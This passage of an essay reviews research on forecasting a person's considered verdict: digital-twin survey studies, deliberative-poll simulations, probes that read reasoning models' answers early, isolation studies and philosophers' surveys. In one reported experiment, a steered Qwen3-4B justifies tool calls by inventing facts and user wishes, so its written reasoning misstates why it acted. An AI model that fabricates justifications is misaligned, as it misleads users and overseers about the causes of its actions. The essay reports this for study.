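When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time. An earlier version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a percentage of people's own consistency, not of all answers. On the same scale, the current 72.8% becomes about 92%, which is less impressive than it sounds because always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

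A predictor can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone is slightly unsure and answers "yes" 88% of the time. Two of her answers will match only about 79% of the time, but a predictor that always predicts "yes" will be right 88% of the time. So there may be more room for improvement than the comparison with retests suggests.

The model didn't need much detail about each person. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy using interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. For games played for real money, the interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with those answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. What people say about themselves may not reveal how they will behave when money is at stake, which is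 a concern for an AI that has to predict how the founder would spend her money.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) got weaker results with entirely new questions. Its twins were based on *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for the model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

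The extra information did help the twins to rank people. The correlation between people's answers and the twins' predictions was 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Ranking can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both is wrong by one point each, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. An AI could similarly predict correctly that the founder cares more about hospitals than most donors do, without being able to predict whether she would choose this one.

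Newer general models did no better overall. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues present in *Centaur* (2024) as a general model of human cognition. It did worse than GPT. Its training data covered many people but did not follow the same people across studies. Peng and colleagues suggest that its older base model or their unfamiliar questions may also have hurt it.

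The contrast with Park and colleagues could be due to the questions or the models, since both differed. Long-held attitudes to religion or politics should be easier to infer from an interview than reactions to a newly invented experiment. The founder's choice involves both, because she has probably held views about medicine for years but has never seen these two applications.

### Groups and individuals

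A model can predict a group's average answer closely while predicting individual answers poorly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives the example of a survey question on which people's average answer was 2.07 and one model's was 1.99. The model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, but people's actual answers varied widely. Across all the models tested on that question, the correlation between predicted and actual individual answers averaged only 0.05.

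*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports correctly predicting the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, without using any individual training records. A prediction of no difference counted as half right. Such predictions might be useful to a government, but they would give the founder only starting odds based on people like her.

Even predictions of group averages can be inaccurate. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the same error as estimating the average by asking ten randomly chosen people.

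The study with the longest time horizon used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 500 people's answers from before 2023 and asked the models to predict how those people answered other questions in 2023, on topics such as health, politics and religion. Without personal information, a model matched 47.8% of answers. The best method, which looked up each person's most relevant earlier answers, matched 53.6%. Personal information improved predictions of how answers were distributed across the group more than it improved predictions of individual answers. The models did worst with unusual people and with questions on which answers varied most. Since the earlier answers were to different questions, the results don't show whether a model could predict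 that someone would change their mind.

### Forecasting a change of mind

Over a short period, a forecast that people will keep their present opinion is hard to beat. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and switched sides 8.1% of the time, so a forecast of no switch would have been right in about 92% of cases. Standard simulations of those people switched sides between two independent answers 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, although nothing had happened in between to change the answer. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about household finances, compares models with a forecast of no change and scores changed and unchanged answers separately, because a model could otherwise look good just by predicting that nobody changes.

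In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue and survey them again. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they studied the arguments, and was 59.2% after a three-day session.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models. They built 498 agents per model, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents to the first survey. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After reading summaries of the arguments and holding discussions in groups of six, the agents favoured halting construction in all six models. The closest model ended with 49.1%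 support for resuming, ten points below the panel's final result. Repeating the panel's first result would have been wrong by only 2.2 points. Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the closest model to 53.8%, mostly because the agents adopted the answers they were given.

In separate experiments on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues started some groups of language-model agents with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups ended up in much the same place wherever they started, as if drawn to an attractor. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended. In five of the six models, agents who couldn't see one another's arguments also finished in nearly the same place as those who could. So if an AI simulated a founder a hundred times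 and every simulation reached the same conclusion, the agreement might reflect the language model more than it reflects her.

The comparison with the Korean panel has limits. The simulated discussion had no experts or moderators, and the agents knew only a few facts about the people they represented. The organisers also didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so many people could have switched in opposite directions while the overall figure stayed at 59%. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three real deliberative polling events changed position relative to one another. The support people expressed during discussions predicted how opinions changed, especially when they justified it well.

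In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) studied America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. They gave five language models each participant's background and the event's balanced briefing materials, then compared how the models' and participants' answers changed on 72 opinion questions. The changes differed most on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether they think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers became less hostile by 0.21 points on average, while GPT-5.1's became more hostile by 0.50 points. Three other models' answers became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the participants' did, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

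Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with unrelated articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the human change. Something other than the arguments must therefore have caused much of the models' apparent change of mind. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because the voters also discussed the issues with one another, while the models in the main test only read the briefings.

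*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found significant differences between how people and models react to single arguments. The differences varied with how the argument was written and which persuasion strategy it used. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead measures people's beliefs after every turn of a conversation. It warns that studying a simulated person who doesn't update as a human would reveals only quirks of the simulator.

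In both deliberative-poll studies the models played the participants, which is a crude kind of simulation, so their failure doesn't show that a direct forecast would fail. A learned predictor could estimate the odds of each later answer from a person's first answers, as the algorithms in the 2018 study did. The America in One Room data are public and include individual answers from before and after the event, so researchers could test such a predictor against a forecast of no change.

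### From minutes and weeks to fifty years

Most of these studies predict quick responses. Participants in the Twin-2K-500 dataset took an average of 145 minutes to answer about 500 questions, or roughly 17 seconds each, which is close to the limit for a *fast* judgement in the 2018 study. Asking them again two weeks later measures whether they give the same quick response twice, since they probably spent very little of that time thinking about the survey.

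Quick responses can be evidence about considered ones, but the two can differ. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first but proves, on careful checking, to be full of mistakes. The founder might have the same experience with a research institute's application.

The studies with the most deliberation covered short periods. The Dutch panel covered a longer period but didn't ask anyone to deliberate. In the 2018 study, the slow time limit for estimation was 17 times the fast one. Fifty years is about six million times longer than that slow limit, and about 6,000 times longer than the Korean panel's three-day session.

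A ten-day retest can't show how answers will change over a year. If the 8.1% of answers that switched sides in ten days were all noise, such as misread questions and momentary doubts, about 92% of answers would still be on their original side after a year. If they were all lasting changes, and people kept switching at the same rate in both directions, the original answer would predict the answer a year later no better than chance. A third survey after twenty days would help distinguish noise from lasting change, since about 15% of answers would have switched if the changes were lasting, but only about 8% if they were noise.

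A much lower rate of lasting change would be almost impossible to detect in this way. If one person in a thousand really changed sides every ten days, noise would hide the change in any ordinary survey. But after fifty years, the chance that someone was still on her original side would be about 51%.

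## Experiments on predicting where a language model's reasoning ends

Researchers can rerun the deliberation of a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, whereas they can't have the founder repeat her fifty years of thinking. They can also record everything the model writes and the internal activity behind it, and stop it at any point. The model picks each word partly at random, so a second run on the same question may take a different path and end with a different answer. By making a forecast early in a run, checking it minutes later and repeating the test thousands of times, researchers can measure how much of a deliberation has to happen before its end becomes predictable.

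### How a probe works

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in one of the models below). A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives 50%, and a z of 2 gives 88%. Researchers adjust the weights until the probabilities fit the known answers from many finished runs, then test the probe on new runs.

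A probe this simple can't solve the question by itself, so if it predicts the answer well halfway through a run, the model's activity must already contain information about that answer.

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer early, the model may not have settled on that answer. Probes can pick up information that the model never uses, as Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that model does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter test, under which a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model to write it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". When Hanna and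 Ameisen switched off the features that represented the coming word, the models became worse at choosing "an". But when completing rhyming couplets, even the larger models they tested seldom planned far ahead.

An AI that is only forecasting a verdict can use a probe that fails this test, because a correct prediction is useful whatever makes it correct. The test matters for the claim that the rest of the reasoning made no difference.

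### Questions the model can answer from memory

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of multiple-choice question, using the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. MMLU-Redux questions cover 57 subjects and mostly test recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to solve.

They tried to predict the final answer from an unfinished run in three ways. The first was an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens so far are most informative and combines the activity at those tokens. They used it because simple probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. The second was to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. The third was to have another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

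On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text took much longer to identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and stayed that confident to the end. One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the answer hardly changed.

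On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually at similar rates. The model seems to have used the written steps to reach its answer, since the answer became readable inside the model at about the same pace as it became apparent in the text.

Predictability also depended on the model. On the recall questions, the probe could predict larger models' answers earlier. For the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. One deliberator may be able to answer a question from memory while another has to work it out. If the founder had run hospitals for thirty years, she might already know most of what she needs to judge the new wing, while someone new to medicine would have to learn it first.

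Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. They report that this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy, and stopping it at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50% and also kept 97%.

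Even a saving of 80% leaves a fifth of the deliberation to simulate. Nobody knows whether the founder's thinking would allow the same savings. If it did, the AI would have to simulate her first ten years of thinking for a question like those in MMLU-Redux, and her first 35 years if the saving were only 30%.

The early-stopping test also uses a measure of success that doesn't quite fit the founder's AI. Boppana and colleagues checked the probe's prediction against the correct answer, not against the answer the model would have given if it had continued. That suits a company that wants correct answers at lower cost, but the founder's AI has to predict her verdict, whether or not it is correct.

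One of the paper's examples shows how an early forecast can go wrong. The model was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe became about 90% confident in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A forecast at step 37 would have been confident and wrong. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy well on average, and about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should fail, so this error doesn't make the probe unreliable.

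Changes of direction in the text are a rough sign that the outcome is still open. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent per step in runs where the probe was highly confident throughout. But they didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. For some models and questions, the prediction tended to shift before the text showed a reconsideration, and for others it tended to shift afterwards.

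### Choices that are readable before the reasoning starts

Some choices are predictable before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They trained simple probes to predict this choice from the activity of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning.

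The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ends in a tool call than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across two models and two sets of requests, AUROC was above 0.9 in all four cases and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The choice predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

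That leaves a sizeable minority of cases in which the reasoning may have changed the choice. The choice is also easy to predict, since the model mostly has to check whether any available tool fits the request. In one of the two sets, a tool call is the right response to about 57% of requests, so always predicting a tool call would do better than a coin toss.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the early signal influences the choice. They averaged the model's activity before runs that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average for the other runs. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activity pushes the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether the push was towards or away from a tool call. Pushing in a direction taken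 from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards a tool call, its reasoning ended with a decision to set the volume to 100. This was typical of one set of requests. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 such reversals in that set, and in 53 of them the model had justified the call by inventing facts, settings or wishes that the user hadn't expressed. A forecaster who read only the reasoning could mistake such a justification for the cause of the choice.

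However, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the model's internal activity throughout the reasoning, not just before it began. Their experiment therefore shows that this kind of activity affects the choice, but not that the choice was already fixed when the reasoning started.

### Tasks the model has to work through

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found tasks on which a probe can predict almost nothing until the reasoning is nearly over. They tested 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained specifically on those tasks.

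In the parity task, the model has to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models went through the list and counted. After the smaller model had processed the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94.

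The question contains the whole list, so the models have all the information they need from the start. But a count of most of the list is little help, because one more occurrence of the digit turns "even" into "odd". Parity is an extreme case, unlike an election, where a candidate who is far ahead with most of the votes counted will almost certainly win.

In another task, the model gets a list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and has to say whether two points are on the same loop. The probe could read the answer only after the reasoning had followed the links to the other point or back to the start. In a third task, the model has to find the largest sum from part of a list of numbers and give that sum's last digit. The probe's accuracy was again close to chance at the beginning of the reasoning.

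On questions about common sense and general knowledge, Xu and colleagues did find early signals, as Boppana and colleagues had. But on almost all tasks, these signals were less accurate than the model's answers when it was told to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough gist that comes from matching familiar patterns rather than from a plan of the reasoning to come.

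The gist can still show when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions, 1.2% of the GPQA questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. These savings are much smaller than those in *Reasoning Theater*, at least partly because the probe had to predict at the beginning rather than whenever it became confident.

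The experiments also tested predictions of how long the reasoning would be. These worked for parity, where a longer list takes longer to count. They didn't work well for the loops, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are, and they were unreliable on most other tasks. Similarly, if the founder could stop whenever she felt finished, her AI might have a good deal of information about her opinions but little about when she would stop.

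If the probe finds the answer only late in the reasoning, this model probably works it out late, but another forecaster could still predict it sooner. A few lines of code can count the digits instantly and predict the model's answer, as long as the model counts correctly. The founder's AI could likewise predict the result of any calculation she would get right, as with the accountant's column of figures, but this doesn't help with the parts of her question that have no agreed method.

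### Answers that change late

An early prediction can also fail because the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal activity from one step to the next and produces text only when it answers. These models usually take a fixed number of steps.

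On a set of logic problems, Chen and colleagues tracked how strongly the model favoured each possible answer after every step. The early steps introduced new candidate answers, and the later ones mostly shifted support between existing candidates. The leading answer continued to change even after the right answer had taken the lead. Chen and colleagues report that later steps corrected answers at a rate of 16.1% and reversed right answers at a rate of 15.6%, so these steps changed many answers but brought almost no net improvement.

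They found the same problem in arithmetic. They trained a small program to estimate how much more progress a run was likely to make, and used the estimate to decide how many more steps to allow. In the best case, this raised a model's accuracy from 71.7% to 78.9% with fewer steps. The gains were usually much smaller, often one or two percentage points.

The models were very small by current standards, and their reasoning lasted only six to ten steps, so larger models may not reverse their answers as often. But the experiments show why a forecast has to specify when the deliberation ends. Suppose the founder would favour the institute from year 30 to year 45 and the hospital in year 50, when she gives her verdict. A forecaster who correctly predicted her opinion in year 40 and took it as her verdict would be wrong.

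### Predicting the answer, its correctness or its stability

A forecaster can predict which answer a model will give, whether that answer will be right, or whether the model would give it again. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a model that makes the same arithmetic mistake in every run will give the same wrong answer each time, and a forecaster might predict that the answer will be wrong without being able to predict the number.

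In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B. He trained a simple probe on the model's activity during the reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be right. After four tokens, the probe's predictions were 76% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.84. He concludes that the model's internal assessment of its own success emerges within a few tokens.

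Much of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting how hard the problem is. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time, as often as the probe. The easy-or-hard label alone gives an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe also scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it picked up some information beyond that label. But each group contained problems of two difficulty levels, so some of that information may also be about difficulty.

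David also limited each run to 512 tokens, a few hundred words. The model hadn't finished by then in 566 of the 1,500 runs, so the probe may partly have been predicting whether the model would finish in time. A company could still use the prediction to decide which problems to send to a larger model. It would be less useful to the founder's AI, because it might indicate that she would find her question difficult but not whether she would choose the hospital.

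In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) measured the stability of a model's answers. They ran the model ten times on each question and scored each run by the fraction of the other nine that gave the same answer. If eight runs ended in "true" and two in "false", each "true" run would score 7/9 and each "false" run 1/9. They then trained a copy of the model to read a single complete run and predict its score in one pass, without writing any reasoning.

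They compared this forecaster with two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same run and estimated how often its answer would recur. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the forecaster put the runs in exactly the right order from least to most stable, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the right one.

| Model and questions | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
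|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, two sets of questions combined | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, three sets combined | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, claims about facts in Wikipedia | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, logic problems | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, mathematical word problems | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

The trained forecaster did much better overall, but for OLMo-3-7B-Think its advantage came mostly from the logic problems. On factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the trained forecaster without special training. No forecaster predicted stability well on the word problems.

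The forecaster relied heavily on the reasoning. In a separate comparison using OLMo-3-7B-Think, its correlation was 0.568 when it was given the question, reasoning and answer, but only 0.316 when it was given just the question and answer. It therefore needs one complete run before it can predict what other runs would do. It also depended on training on similar questions. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, the correlations were between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on the third set raised them to between 0.193 and 0.539.

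Using the forecaster takes less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation that the two larger models needed. Training it takes a lot of computation, however, because the stability forecasts on OLMo-3-7B-Think required 45,000 runs, ten on each of 4,500 questions.

A stability forecast could help the founder's AI if she asked for the most common verdict across a hundred versions of her deliberation. The AI could simulate one version, note its verdict and estimate how many of the others would agree. This would avoid 99 simulations, but the AI would still have to run the first, including whatever boredom and despair she would feel over those fifty years.

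Levy and colleagues also trained a forecaster to predict which parts of a question mattered to the answer. If a model gives a certain answer in nine runs out of ten, but in only three out of ten after someone deletes a piece of evidence from the question, that piece scores (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.67. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, the trained forecaster reached a correlation of 0.731, compared with 0.690 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.672 for GPT-5.4. Levy and colleagues say that removing the reasoning substantially hurt this forecast too, but the drop they report is small, from 0.723 to 0.714.

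This is close to predicting whether the founder's verdict would change if one bleak report were missing from her reading, which would be useful to her AI. But Levy and colleagues deleted parts of the question rather than the reasoning, so their results don't show whether a forecaster could tell if a bad stretch in the middle of a deliberation had changed its conclusion.

### From reasoning models to people

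The contrast between recall and step-by-step work probably applies to people in some form. A doctor can name the capital of France at once but has to work through an unfamiliar tax form, and a friend could predict the first answer much more easily than the second. The founder's question involves both. She may already have a firm view about how much it matters to treat patients now, which could be read from her letters or an emulation of her brain. But her response to arguments she hasn't met may not be readable anywhere until she has thought about them.

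An AI with an emulation of the founder could run it for one afternoon and record its activity, which is the kind of access a probe needs. But the probes in these experiments were trained on hundreds or thousands of finished runs by the same model. The AI would have to train its probe on the founder's shorter decisions instead, and Levy and colleagues' forecaster did poorly even when only the type of question changed.

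The questions were also much easier to score than hers, because nearly all of them had a right answer and a short list of possible responses. Her choice between hospital and institute also has only two options, but there may be no right answer to lead different runs to the same conclusion. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving reasoning models questions about values and measuring how often repeated runs agree and how early a probe can predict the result.

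Levy and colleagues limited their runs to 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words of English, which most people could read in under half an hour. Fifty years is about a million times longer. They also left the mathematical word problems out of the Qwen3.5-2B tests because the reasoning was too long for their computing power, so the best result in the table excludes the model's longest deliberations.

None of these experiments measured anything like boredom or despair, and such reasoning models are not known to tire or lose hope as people do. A model's learned weights stay the same throughout a run, and every new run starts from the same condition. The founder's brain, however, would change as she slept, fell ill and grew older, and she would carry those changes from one year into the next. Even a probe that could read her verdict perfectly on the first afternoon would not capture how twelve years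 alone with the question might change it.

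## What long-term studies show about boredom, despair and changes of view

Researchers have recorded the moods of small crews confined together for a year or more, and have surveyed the same philosophers twice, eleven years apart. No experimenter has left anyone alone with a single question for twelve years. The founder's AI could use the existing records to estimate how often long isolation makes people miserable and how much a person's views drift, but it would learn much less about whether the misery causes the drift.

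### Who became depressed in isolation

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days to simulate a flight to Mars and back. They were healthy volunteers with careers similar to those of astronauts, and they filled in weekly questionnaires about depression, mood, stress and conflict. Basner, Dinges and colleagues analysed their answers in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014).

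The crew's average depression score was low, at 2.2 out of 100, and one man accounted for almost all of it. He reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the 74 weeks, but his score reached the mild range in only seven weeks and the moderate range in one. Another man developed insomnia and had more lapses on a weekly attention test than the other five combined. Two others kept unusual hours, one of them living on a 25-hour day. The remaining two showed no sign of disturbance.

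These differences appeared early and lasted. On average, 55% of the variation in the men's answers came from stable differences between them. Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter test might reveal who is vulnerable, so a few months of observation might show the founder's AI whether she is resilient.

Six people are too few to establish this, and some of them may have hidden their distress. Before the mission, the unhappy man scored 25 out of 100 on a test of how favourably people present themselves, while the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of the others ticked no symptom of depression on any of the 74 questionnaires.

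Antarctic winter crews provide larger numbers, but the results depend heavily on whether researchers count diagnosed disorders or complaints. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a study of a Japanese expedition, cites earlier work that found diagnosed psychiatric disorders in 5.2% of crew members. *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine* reports complaints of poor sleep, headaches and low mood in about 95% of the team at a Ukrainian station during winter, and in about half at other times of year. Most of these complaints would probably not affect a decision about a hospital.

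If people like the founder had a 5.2% chance of a disorder every year, about 93% of them would have at least one in fifty years. The AI still couldn't get the rate of *lasting* despair from this figure. *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* pools 14 missions with 140 people in total. If each stay lasted about a year, a 1% yearly rate of lasting despair would produce one or two cases among them, and a 3% rate about four. Two or three cases would be unsurprising at either rate, but the two rates imply very different odds of lasting despair over fifty years.

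Some of the low mood in Antarctica seems to follow the seasons. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol* found higher average depression and anxiety scores at midwinter than in summer. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* found that positive mood dipped at midwinter at Concordia station, but people reported little negative mood throughout, perhaps because they were reluctant to admit distress. A forecaster might be able to ignore a dip that passes when the sun returns, unless it came at the end of the deliberation.

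None of this shows whether a bad winter changes what someone thinks is worth doing. Basner and colleagues did not measure boredom, values or moral judgement. Their study was one of many experiments on the mission, 21 of them psychological, so other teams may have relevant data. *During the Long Way to Mars* looked at how the same six men assessed emotional stimuli, but that is very different from choosing between a hospital and a research institute.

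### Slowing down without stopping

All six men in the Mars experiment were free to leave, and none did. This is weaker evidence of patience than it seems, because their combined time in confinement was only about eight and a half years. If each man had a 10% chance per year of giving up, there would be a 41% chance that nobody left, but at that rate only about one person in 200 would last fifty years. One person left an earlier isolation experiment in Moscow on day 63, but Basner and colleagues think the likely cause was a conflict at a New Year's party rather than boredom.

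The Mars crew slowed down instead. They rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission and between 30 and 33 after that, and they slept more as time went on. Basner and colleagues recommend finding ways to deal with monotony and boredom after the first quarter. The Concordia crew used every coping strategy less at midwinter, including avoidance. Over fifty years, a bored founder might likewise do far less thinking than the time allows.

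The Mars crew's physical activity fell steeply at first, kept falling slowly, and then rose sharply near the end. Physical activity isn't the same as mental effort, but if the founder's effort followed the same pattern, she might do much of her serious thinking in the last few years. A low mood in those years would have little time to fade before the deliberation ended.

Boredom can also make people look for something new. In an experiment published in 2014, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button that would give them an electric shock. Among those who had said earlier that they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one. A founder with nothing to do but think might similarly turn to a strange argument because it is new, though the experiment doesn't show that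 she would end up believing it.

### Passing moods and moral judgement

Psychologists have directly tested whether mood changes moral judgements, mostly by inducing disgust. In a typical experiment, some participants smell or taste something revolting, and then all participants judge how wrong an act was. Psychologists call this disgust *incidental* because it is unrelated to the act.

Landy and Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. Disgust made judgements slightly harsher, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11). At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time.

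Even that may be too high. Experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't, which is called publication bias. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for it, d fell to −0.01, which is essentially zero. They also say that confounds in many of the experiments make 0.11 an upper bound. A correction for missing studies depends on assumptions about what is missing, so new data are more convincing. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* tested 1,412 people and found no direct effect, and no sign that disgust had more effect on people who were especially sensitive to their bodily states.

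A lasting tendency to feel disgust is more closely related to moral judgement. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how wrong they judge things to be, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their judgements. The correlation doesn't show that disgust causes the judgements, since a strict upbringing, for example, could affect both.

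The founder's AI could measure such a tendency on the first day, as part of her character, without simulating anything. Ten years of despair are harder to classify, because they might affect her judgement as little as a bad smell does or become part of her character.

I think the disgust experiments are a good reason to doubt that a passing bad mood directly distorts judgement very much. But they don't test despair, and they cover minutes rather than years. The experimenter also chooses the scenario and decides when the session ends, so a participant's mood can't affect which arguments she looks for or when she stops looking, which could be two of the most important effects of mood.

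### Philosophers eleven years later

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. Thirty questions appeared in both surveys, and some philosophers responded both times. They are a better comparison for the founder than people estimating the weight of a blue whale, because they think about such questions for a living and many of the questions have no agreed answer.

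PhilPapers measures change by *swing*, how much an answer gained or lost compared with the other answers to the same question. Most swings among people who answered both surveys were below two percentage points, but consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, had a swing of −4.0, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had a swing of +4.4.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the survey's small swings could hide many changes of mind. Its organisers take the swings to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Among the same people, support for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, went from 54.9% to 56.4%, while anti-realism went from 30.6% to 27.6% and other answers made up the rest. Those totals are possible if anywhere from 3% to 89% of people changed their answers. The true figure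 is probably much nearer 3%, but we can't tell that from the totals, and the founder's AI has to predict one person rather than a total.

The largest shift, on the trolley problem, may have had little to do with reflection. In that problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Among people who answered both surveys and chose a side, the share who would divert it fell from 92% to 86%.

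The 2020 survey added a related question, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who wouldn't push him, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first. Among everyone who chose a side, the share who would divert the trolley was 89.2% when the trolley question came first and 77.5% when the footbridge question did. If half of them saw the footbridge question first, adding it would by itself lower the overall share by about six points, which is as large as the whole change over eleven years.

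This is path dependence within a single sitting, among people professionally trained in this kind of question. The effect might disappear over decades, because the founder would have time to consider both cases in both orders. Or she might settle on a principle after the first case and interpret everything later in light of it.

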